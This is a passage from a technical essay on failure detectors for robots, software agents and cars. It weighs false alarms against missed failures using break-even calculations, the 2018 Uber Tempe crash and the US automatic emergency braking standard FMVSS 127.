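In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures had a moment from which the robot could recover if it was allowed to choose either action, compared with 14 if it could only continue. The other 32 were unrecoverable even from the earliest saved point. In the last two rows, where the researchers had weakened the VLA by disturbing its movements, the routine made things worse. That may be because the VLA could often recover by itself, and the routine used up 20 or 30 of its remaining steps. So whether a failing run can be saved depends on the remedy as well as the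 robot's state.

The opportunity to recover also ends early. In the 14 failures where the robot could have recovered by continuing, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. In runs that included a grasp and a drop, the horizon came about 7 steps after the first attempt to grasp and 34 steps before the object fell, so an observer might have seen nothing wrong at that point. With the recovery routine, the median horizon was step 64. When the only option was to continue, every detector tested raised more than half of its comparable alarms after the horizon. An alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so much of the lateness comes from how soon these runs go wrong.

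Other researchers have started to measure warnings in a similar way. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) labelled the last useful moment to intervene when a robot carries loose parts on a tray-like carrier. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) measures warning time both from the end of the run and from a simulator's estimate of when failure becomes unavoidable.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

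A robot that can no longer save a run can still abandon it and start again. Stopping and resetting has no recoverability horizon, but it costs a reset and a new attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived a formula for the highest false-alarm rate at which this response is still worthwhile:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_fail − t_alarm) / (Δ + C_never)

The unit of cost is one reset. The table defines each term and gives its value for OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks. This example uses a simple detector that counts how long it has been since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between two checks.

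| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f* | Break-even false-alarm rate | To be calculated |
| p | Failure prevalence | 13.72% |
| d | Share of failed runs in which the detector raises an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one step of robot time | 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 |
| T_fail | Length of a failed run that nobody stops | 220 steps |
| t_alarm | Average time of the alarm in a failed run | Step 133 |
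| Δ | Cost of a false alarm before the new attempt: one reset, minus the time saved by cutting the run short | 0.944 |
| C_never | Expected cost of completing a task from a fresh start with no detector | 0.297 |

The researchers weighted time so that a typical successful run, which takes 97 steps, counts as a tenth of a reset. On average, false alarms came at step 62 in runs that would have finished at step 116, so each one saved 54 steps, or 0.056 resets. This is why Δ is slightly below 1.

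The top of the formula is the benefit. A run that times out needs a reset anyway, so a true alarm saves only the time between the alarm and the timeout:

0.00103 × (220 − 133) = 0.0897 resets.

There are 0.1372/0.8628 = 0.159 failing runs for each good one, and the detector catches 87.9% of them. The benefit per good run is therefore

0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 = 0.0125 resets.

The bottom of the formula is the cost of one false alarm. The robot pays for the reset and then has to do the whole job again, with the usual risk of failing:

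0.944 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets.

Dividing the two gives

f* = 0.0125 / 1.241 = 1.01%.

The researchers set the detector's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On new runs the rate was 7.25%, seven times the break-even rate. Acting on the alarms added 0.0835 resets per completed task, an increase of 28% compared with ignoring them. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

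An ideal detector, which recognises every failing run at its first step, would not allow a much higher false-alarm rate. It would save all 220 steps of a failed run, worth 0.227 resets, but a false alarm would still waste the equivalent of more than a whole reset. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate would be between 2.8% and 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, depending on when the false alarms came, and between 2.0% and 2.4% for π0.5. Few of the detectors in the previous section have false-alarm rates that low.

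These figures depend on a value for time that the researchers assumed and did not measure in a workplace. They also tried valuing the time of a typical successful run at 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and using the detector led to a net loss at every value. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives a break-even value of about 1.3 resets, so the detector would be worth using only where a reset was quicker or cheaper than the job. That is plausible if resetting means moving an arm back to its starting position, but less so if someone has to walk over, clear up and lay out the objects again.

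### High scores without savings

The same team tested other detectors, including their own version of SAFE. They set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but on unfamiliar tasks the rate averaged 26.5%. SAFE's developers had seen a similar overshoot on new tasks. In RESCUE, acting on these alarms added about half a reset to each completed task.

Developers choosing a detector by the usual measures would have seen little sign of this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assessed 15 combinations of detector and test set with five such measures, including the area under the ROC curve, a score that combines delay with precision, and the share of alarms that came before the recoverability horizon. Of the 75 resulting verdicts, 61 were favourable. But none of the 15 combinations had a favourable result when the researchers tested whether acting on the alarms cost less than never intervening.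 The results are not independent, because the measures are related and some test sets share runs, so the counts illustrate the disagreement between the usual measures and the cost comparison but do not estimate how often it occurs.

Part of the disagreement comes from run length, which gave failures away because all 262 ended in a timeout at step 220. SAFE had to correct for the same problem. When the researchers compared only the early part of each run, the simple detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A rule that stopped every run at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, came close to breaking even, adding 0.004 resets per task. The simple detector added about 20 times as many.

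Choosing each threshold to minimise cost did not make the detectors useful either. In five of eight cases, the lowest-cost threshold was so high that the detector raised no alarms on new runs. Replacing the reset with the recovery routine cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but the researchers still could not show a saving on the two main sets of tasks.

With the weakened VLA, which failed more often, the SAFE-style detector had a lower cost than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a setting where 34% of runs failed. Frequent failures alone did not make monitoring worthwhile. In a setting where 58% of runs failed, a detector that caught every failure in time could have had a false-alarm rate of about 10% before its cost exceeded that of never intervening. The simple detector's rate was 9.7%, but it missed some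 failures and caught others late, and it added 0.26 resets to the cost of each task.

### Rescued runs and broken runs

If the aim is to finish more tasks, and time matters less, the calculation is simpler. An intervention rescues some runs that would have failed and breaks some that would have succeeded. It raises the success rate when

(share of runs that would fail) × (share of those rescued) > (share that would succeed) × (share of those broken).

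Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this rule on software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Their detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, better than almost any robot detector described above. With one agent, acting on its alarms cut the success rate on a set of research questions from 64% to 38%, because the agent coped badly with being interrupted. Acting on the alarms helped only in a text-based household simulation where the agent failed about 89% of the time. In a pilot there, interventions rescued 12% of failing runs and broke 56% of good ones. The expected change is

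0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56 = 4.5 percentage points,

and a larger test found a gain of 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks, with and without the intervention, before anyone switches it on.

A better probability estimate does not solve this problem. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restarted software agents from the same point and compared continuing, giving up and handing over to an expert. When the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of situations and giving up in 48%. The expert could still save the first group but not the second, and the risk score did not distinguish them. Correcting a score to closely match the true failure rates did not improve the decisions based on it. Training the same model to predict the benefit of handing over, instead of the chance of failure, removed about four-fifths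 of the loss from bad decisions.

For robots, this suggests looking for interventions that do little damage when the alarm is false. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) uses a detector similar to SAFE, but an alarm makes the arm retrace its recent movements and try again. The objects stay where they are, so nobody has to reset the scene. In *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an alarm makes the VLA rewrite the part of its plan that the arm has not yet carried out. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a general-purpose AI model watch the robot, reword the instruction when progress stalls, and take over the arm briefly if that fails. All three systems completed more simulated tasks than the same robot model alone.

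| System and robot model | Success without intervention | Success with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Retrace and retry, SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Retrace and retry, π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| Retrace and retry, π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Rewrite the plan, model based on π0.5 | 61.4% | 68.9% |
| Reword or take over, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.5% | 70.5% |

These gains are compatible with the RESCUE results, which include penalties for time and resets. In the last row, the robot spent 87% of the elapsed time waiting for the supervising model to answer. The retrace-and-retry tests allowed twice the usual number of steps, but so did the comparison runs.

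The gains also shrink as the robot gets better, because there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to break. Landeg and Tambe point out that on one set of tasks π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so breaking 1% of its good runs would outweigh rescuing every bad one. On longer tasks, a more sensitive threshold combined with longer retreats reduced its success rate by 1.9 points. Shen and colleagues calculated that, to avoid a net loss, a robot with a 95% success rate would have to keep about 98% of its successes, even if the intervention rescued the same share of failures as theirs did (43.5%). Their system kept 90.4%. Some of the 11 lost runs may have been bad luck, since all of them also failed when the robot simply received its original instruction again at regular intervals.

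Intervening after alarms can make many good runs fail and still increase the overall success rate if most of the alarms are real. In *MOON* (2026), robot navigation agents failed in 45% of the alarmed runs that would have succeeded without intervention, and succeeded in 44% of those that would have failed. These effects would cancel out if about half of the alarms were false. Only 29% were false, so the interventions helped overall.

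There is less evidence from physical robots. In a packing task, the detector in *RoboMonitor* (2026) caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them without help. The detector triggered no needless recoveries in 40 trials. That is encouraging, but with so few trials the true rate of needless recoveries could still be around 7%, which would be too high for the stop-and-reset response in RESCUE.

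### Adding harm to the calculation

RESCUE's costs cover time and resets. A person standing beside the robot adds another, which is the chance that a failing run will hurt them. The following calculation is not in the paper. It uses the paper's inputs for OpenVLA-OFT and the simple detector, and adds an average harm of H resets to every failure that the detector does not stop, including all failures when there is no detector. If an alarm averts a fraction e of the harm, the break-even rate becomes

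f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × [c × (T_fail − t_alarm) + e × H] / [Δ + C_never + H × p / (1 − p)].

H also appears at the bottom because a false alarm leads to another attempt, which may fail and hurt someone.

Suppose first that alarms avert all the harm, so e = 1. Acting on the alarms is then better than ignoring them when H is above about 0.6 resets, the value at which the break-even rate equals the detector's actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%. With π0.5, the threshold is about 1.4 resets. So the paper's conclusion reverses if the average failure does even a modest amount of harm.

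Late alarms weaken this result, as the next table shows for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Share of the harm that an alarm averts | Harm per failure at which the detector breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 resets |
| 50% | 1.3 resets |
| 40% | 1.8 resets |
| 10% | 32 resets |
| Less than about 8% | It never does |

The 40% row applies when the danger is spread evenly over the run, because an alarm at step 133 leaves 87 of the 220 steps, or 40%, to come. If the harm happens earlier, perhaps when the robot first drops something, the alarm may prevent nothing. In that case, no value of H makes the detector worthwhile, because every false alarm exposes the person to another risky attempt. The limit of about 8% is the false-alarm rate divided by the share of failures caught (7.25%/87.9%).

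H is an average over all failures, most of which hurt nobody. If one failure in 1,000 causes an injury, an average of 0.6 resets corresponds to an injury equivalent to 600 resets. If each reset takes a worker five minutes, that is 50 hours of work, and many injuries are worse than that. If one failure in a million causes an injury, the break-even injury is equivalent to 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An operator therefore needs to know how often task failures injure people. That rate can't be learned from RESCUE, because its tests took place entirely in simulation and every failure was a robot running out of time.

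The calculation also assumes that the detector catches dangerous failures as often as it catches timeouts. This is doubtful here, because the detector raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for a while. It can detect a stuck arm but may miss one that is swinging about. If it catches dangerous failures no more often than it interrupts good runs, acting on its alarms cannot reduce the harm per completed task.

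Giving serious failures more weight when training a detector can make it alarm far more often. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained a detector this way for a simulated wheeled robot, with weights of 1 for straying off course, 5 for a near miss and 25 for a collision. The detector predicted 97% of collisions, up from 85%, but its false-alarm rate, measured over short stretches of driving, was 41%. When the weights also increased with speed, poor sensing and nearby obstacles, it predicted 98% of collisions, with a false-alarm rate of 80%. In the main simulation, which had near misses but no collisions, Ferzana also compared versions of the detector at the same false-alarm rate. The weighting then made almost no difference to the share of serious events caught, 98.6% against 98.4%. Most of the improvement had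 come from making the detector more sensitive, which a designer could have done by lowering the alarm threshold.

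## The Uber crash in Tempe: braking held back to avoid false alarms

A designer can also reduce needless interventions by making the machine wait before it acts on an alarm. Uber did this with its self-driving test cars, and on 18 March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software acted as a failure detector because it looked for coming collisions and could brake in response. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

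### The last six seconds

Shortly before 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching at 44 mph (71 km/h). It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. Its radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Car's response |
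|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
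| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car tracked Herzberg until the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly in the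 last few seconds only because it was about to turn right at the next junction.

### One second of suppression

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back any planned braking for one second (Uber called this action suppression) while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but she got no alert when it began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* places the alert at the start of the suppression, but in the NTSB timeline it came at the end.

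If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The car could rarely have used the hard-braking option. If avoiding an obstacle already requires more braking than the limit allows, it will usually require even more a second later, when a car travelling at 43 mph is 19 metres closer. The car would therefore brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, for example because the obstacle had started to move away.

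The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost, though the NTSB did not publish one. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed at that point would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second,

or about 17 mph. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have raised this to about 30 mph, still well below the actual 39 mph. By the end of the suppression, full braking could have removed only about 3 mph. The delay had reduced e, the share of the harm that an intervention can avert, almost to zero. The software's alarm was correct, but a measure against false alarms had turned it into a missed failure.

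### Why Uber held back the brakes

Uber told investigators it was worried that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and make needless extreme manoeuvres. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reported leaked figures for one week in March 2017 that give some evidence of this kind of problem. On one Arizona road, the cars averaged 2 miles between "bad experiences", which included braking too hard and jerking, or one every 2 minutes 40 seconds at 45 mph.

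These figures date from a year before the crash and do not separate needless braking from justified but rough braking. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, warned against drawing conclusions from a single week in comments on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But according to Business Insider, hard braking made one test operator so ill that he could not stand, and an Uber manager who then tried the car himself suspended the route until engineers fixed the fault.

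Needless braking can also cause crashes. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* points out that drivers often follow too closely to stop in time if the car in front brakes hard. It suggests that a self-driving car could brake readily when the road behind is empty, and require more certainty when another car is close behind. The threshold for braking would then change from moment to moment with the harm a false alarm could do.

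Uber's crash record is consistent with this danger but does not prove it. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report how many of those 25 followed needless braking, and a car that brakes for good reason can also be hit from behind.

Business Insider's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* (2018) cites employees and documents as evidence that Uber may have turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, who was due to take a ride in about April. The NTSB's final report mentions only the concern about false alarms.

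The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" while a system is in development. It objected to combining suppression with a design that would not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and to the lack of other safeguards.

### The missing layers

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which US rules did not require at the time. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. These were real technical obstacles, but Uber did not replace the protection it had removed.

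Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

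Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB noted that a second operator could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention. The driver also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

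On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

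The operator looked up at about the time the suppression began, which the NTSB concluded was too late for her to avoid the collision. The one second that the software set aside for a human takeover could therefore help only someone who had already noticed the danger on their own. Quartz also pointed out that test drivers apparently lacked full information about what the car was detecting.

The last safeguard was Uber's supervision of its operators. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* reports a Tempe staff of 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Company rules banned hand-held phones and required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings,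 although she had driven the route 73 times.

Uber already had evidence that this human layer was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the others, but did not start checking routinely to find out how common the problem was. The suppression that reduced needless braking, the disabled Volvo braking and the switch to a single operator all depended on that operator paying attention.

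This operator looked away for a third of the time, so a hazard appearing at a random moment had about a one-in-three chance of occurring while she was looking away. Some glances are short enough to do no harm, and one trip cannot represent 254 people, but even a much lower chance of inattention would be poor for a final safeguard. The layers were also not independent, because better software can make its supervisor less attentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people notice a system's failures less reliably when it seldom fails.

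### One crash and the choice of threshold

Early news reports blamed the crash on a badly chosen threshold. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed a leak that the software had detected Herzberg but decided that "it didn't need to react right away". Another leak claimed that Uber had tuned the software too far toward ignoring harmless objects, such as floating plastic bags. *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* compared such stories with the NTSB's final report and found them largely inaccurate.

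The investigation found that the software had predicted the wrong path for Herzberg and then delayed its response. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would stay outside the car's path, often classifying her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. Lowering the braking threshold would have been a poor remedy, because a car sensitive enough to brake for an object in the next lane would also brake for much of the ordinary traffic around it. Keeping her earlier positions would have given the software better evidence, which can reduce both false alarms and misses.

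The crash shows that suppression could delay a correct alarm until braking was almost useless, but not how often this happened or whether a shorter delay would have been worth the extra false alarms. To answer those questions, Uber would have needed to know how often suppression began, how often the emergency was real, and how much harm the needless braking would have done. The NTSB's report contains none of these figures.

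One death also does not establish a reliable rate. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. If all those trips had carried the same risk, one death would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one death in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. But the risk changed as Uber updated the software and removed the second operator. In addition, people study this route only because someone died on it.

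### The Board's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. It attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

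The Board also named Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a factor, along with weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. According to IEEE Spectrum, a state committee set up to oversee self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention action suppression. But the NTSB found separately that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had increased that risk.

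Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, after changing the software and the safeguards around it.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an emergency | One-second suppression | No suppression |
| Unavoidable collision | Alert and gradual slowdown | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
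| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Object changes type | Software discards earlier positions | Software keeps them |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Not expected to cross | May be about to cross |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Check on the driver's attention | Occasional review of recordings | Alarm after several seconds of looking away, with a report to a supervisor |
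| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber resolved the two obstacles to using Volvo's braking by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system would control the brakes. It also created a separate safety department and limited operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. Some of the technical changes were in preparation before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

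Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. In the simulation, it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That would have prevented the collision without emergency braking.

Uber also told investigators that removing the suppression had not increased hard braking for false alarms. This suggests the suppression was unnecessary at the new top speed, but it may have been needed at the old one. At the 7 m/s² limit, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. A slower car has more time to check whether a hazard is real before it has to brake hard, so its software will raise fewer emergency alarms, true or false.

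## Automatic emergency braking: how a regulator weighs both errors

Uber set its own rules for when its test cars could brake, after switching off the factory braking system in its Volvos. Most new cars now have such a system, called automatic emergency braking (AEB), and a US regulator has had to decide how well it must work. AEB monitors the road ahead with cameras, radar or both, and brakes when a crash seems imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. It is a failure detector for a human driver. A missed failure is a crash it could have prevented, and a false alarm is hard braking on a clear road.

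AEB operates on a larger scale than any robot that works near people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have kept a promise to fit AEB to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) that they sell in the US. Years of ordinary driving have therefore produced records of both errors, though the records of needless braking are much poorer.

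### What FMVSS 127 requires

The manufacturers' promise covered only low speeds, with tests at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), and most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds. In 2021 Congress ordered a binding rule, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains the rule and the agency's replies to critics.

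The system must warn the driver and brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph, and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. On a test track, the car must stop or slow without touching a dummy car or dummy pedestrian. The dummy-car tests go up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing and 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly. The pedestrian tests take place in both daylight and darkness, because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

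A car has to pass every run NHTSA chooses to make. Several manufacturers and suppliers wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in five runs out of seven. A system that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass that test about 85% of the time but would complete seven clean runs only about 21% of the time. NHTSA argued that repeated attempts suit a new technology and that AEB is now mature enough not to need them.

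The standard also covers failures of the detector itself. A warning light must come on if the system is faulty, a sensor is blocked, or the software has reduced its own performance below the required level. It need not come on just because a slippery road makes stopping distances longer. IIHS told the agency about two cars that had not warned their drivers of a problem, one with a radar knocked out of line in a crash and the other with a camera left crooked by a windscreen replacement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' group, feared the opposite error, that the light would come on too often and mislead drivers about what to do.

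Carmakers are not allowed to install a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. They may let another setting disable it, such as a towing mode in which automatic braking would be unsafe. A driver tired of false alarms therefore has no simple way to silence them, which makes the false-alarm rate more important.

### Two tests for needless braking

FMVSS 127 includes two situations in which a car should not brake. In one, the car drives at 50 mph towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those used to cover trenches at roadworks. The plate is 25 millimetres thick and harmless, but such plates have caused errors in some sensors. In the other, the car drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two stationary dummy cars, one in each adjacent lane. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking.

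In either test, the system may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration to the driver's own braking, about a third of the deceleration in a full emergency stop. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero because passengers can feel 0.25 g and it might confuse the driver. NHTSA replied that testers cannot easily distinguish very light braking from wind and friction, and that braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash.

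Suppliers and carmakers objected that two staged scenes show little about real roads, and that a manufacturer could program a car to pass them. The agency agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" but kept them as a minimum. It accepted that the curved-road and turning scenes in the equivalent United Nations regulation were realistic, but did not add them.

Passing two scenes cannot establish a false-alarm rate. By the 3/n rule from the first section, a manufacturer would need to drive about 300,000 miles in varied conditions without a needless stop to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one per 100,000 miles.

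The agency had suggested two alternatives that might have produced broader evidence, and it adopted neither.

| Alternative | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers keep documents showing that they followed recognised engineering standards to prevent false braking | Volkswagen: development is the best stage at which to prevent false braking | Mitsubishi: nobody can foresee every false alarm. Fiat Chrysler: a standard should test the finished car |
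| Cars record key data whenever AEB cuts speed by more than 12 mph | NTSB: without data, investigators will struggle to tell what the system did in a crash | Bosch: a recorder cannot show whether braking was reasonable. Volkswagen: that would usually take camera images, which most cars cannot store |

NHTSA said it could demand documents and existing data during an investigation, and could consider recorders later in a wider review. But an investigation normally starts after something has gone wrong. With routine records from every car, the agency could have compared models and noticed a rising false-alarm rate before many drivers complained.

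### Whether avoiding contact means braking too soon

The carmakers objected mainly that a car required to avoid all contact must brake earlier, when its evidence is weaker, and so will brake needlessly more often. Honda said current systems would have to act with "significantly reduced recognition reliability". Many manufacturers preferred a mixed standard, with no contact at low speeds and a required reduction in speed above that. For pedestrians, the Alliance proposed no contact up to 30 km/h and impacts of no more than 25 km/h at higher speeds, which it said would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%.

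Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h (50 mph) towards a stationary obstacle and can immediately brake at 8 m/s². The next table gives roughly the latest moment it can start braking, measured as the time left before it would hit the obstacle at its present speed.

| Impact speed allowed | Latest moment to brake |
|---|---|
| No contact | 1.39 seconds |
| 10 km/h | 1.37 seconds |
| 25 km/h | 1.25 seconds |
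| 40 km/h | 1.04 seconds |

Allowing a light bump gains almost no time, because a braking car covers very little ground in its last moments. Allowing a 40 km/h impact gains a third of a second, but a crash at that speed is serious. The initial speed matters more, because a car travelling at 40 km/h can wait until 0.69 seconds before impact to brake and still avoid contact, while a car at 80 km/h must brake twice as early. The carmakers' case is therefore strongest on the high test speeds, which NHTSA considered separately from the ban on contact.

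A small delay in braking may still be useful with pedestrians. At 60 km/h, a system that is allowed to hit at 25 km/h can brake 0.18 seconds later than one that must avoid the collision. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 25 centimetres, which could show whether someone at the kerb is stepping out or waiting.

Honda and Nissan also said that the driver may intend to steer around the obstacle. Moving a car 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 80 km/h, AEB would therefore have to brake about half a second before an alert driver had to swerve, and that driver would consider the braking a false alarm. The agency answered that swerving works only if the next lane is clear and the driver is skilful enough, and that the rule lets manufacturers decide how AEB responds to steering.

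More broadly, the agency answered that a better system can reduce both errors, just as better evidence can raise a detector's whole ROC curve. Honda had given the example of a road that bends left with a car parked on the right, directly in front of the sensors. The agency said that a system that recognises the bend does not need to brake. Luminar, a sensor company that stood to gain from a rule favouring better sensors, agreed that existing technology could avoid contact.

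The test results gave this answer some support. None of the 11 vehicles in the agency's 2020 research met every requirement. Of six vehicles from model year 2023, at least one passed all the pedestrian tests. One avoided the dummy car at least once in every condition, but succeeded in only two of five runs in the hardest. In IIHS's ratings of 2023 models, which draw on manufacturers' data as well as its own tests, 33 of 194 systems avoided the pedestrian dummy in every daytime condition, and 12 of 114 did so in every condition at night. These results show that avoiding contact is possible, but they don't measure how often the same cars would brake needlessly in traffic, which was the carmakers' concern.

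### The estimated benefits and the price of a false alarm

| NHTSA estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | At least 362 |
| Non-fatal injuries prevented or reduced per year | 24,321 |
| Annual cost of better software | $282 million |
| Annual cost of an extra radar on 5% of vehicles | $72 million |
| Value of the benefits over the vehicles' lifetime | $6.18 billion to $7.61 billion |
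| Benefits minus costs | $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion |

The ranges come from two ways of discounting future benefits, and all amounts are in 2020 dollars. The rule costs between $550,000 and $680,000 for each equivalent life saved. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, so by this estimate the rule's benefits far exceed its costs.

The $354 million total covers only software and radar, and the summary of benefits and costs has no separate entry for needless braking. NHTSA expected well-designed systems to avoid this error. It also set the two minimum tests and warned that it might treat excessive false braking as a safety defect, which can lead to a recall.

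Leaving false alarms unpriced would matter only if the rule caused enough extra ones. Spread over the roughly 16 million new light vehicles Americans buy each year, the rule costs about $22 per vehicle and has a net benefit of about $360 to $450. If it caused one extra needless hard stop per vehicle per year for 15 years, an average harm of $24 to $30 per stop would erase that benefit. If all the harm came from crashes costing $50,000 each, that would mean one crash in roughly every 1,700 to 2,100 needless stops. The number of stops and the cost per crash are illustrative assumptions, and the agency would need to measure both before it could rule out a net loss.

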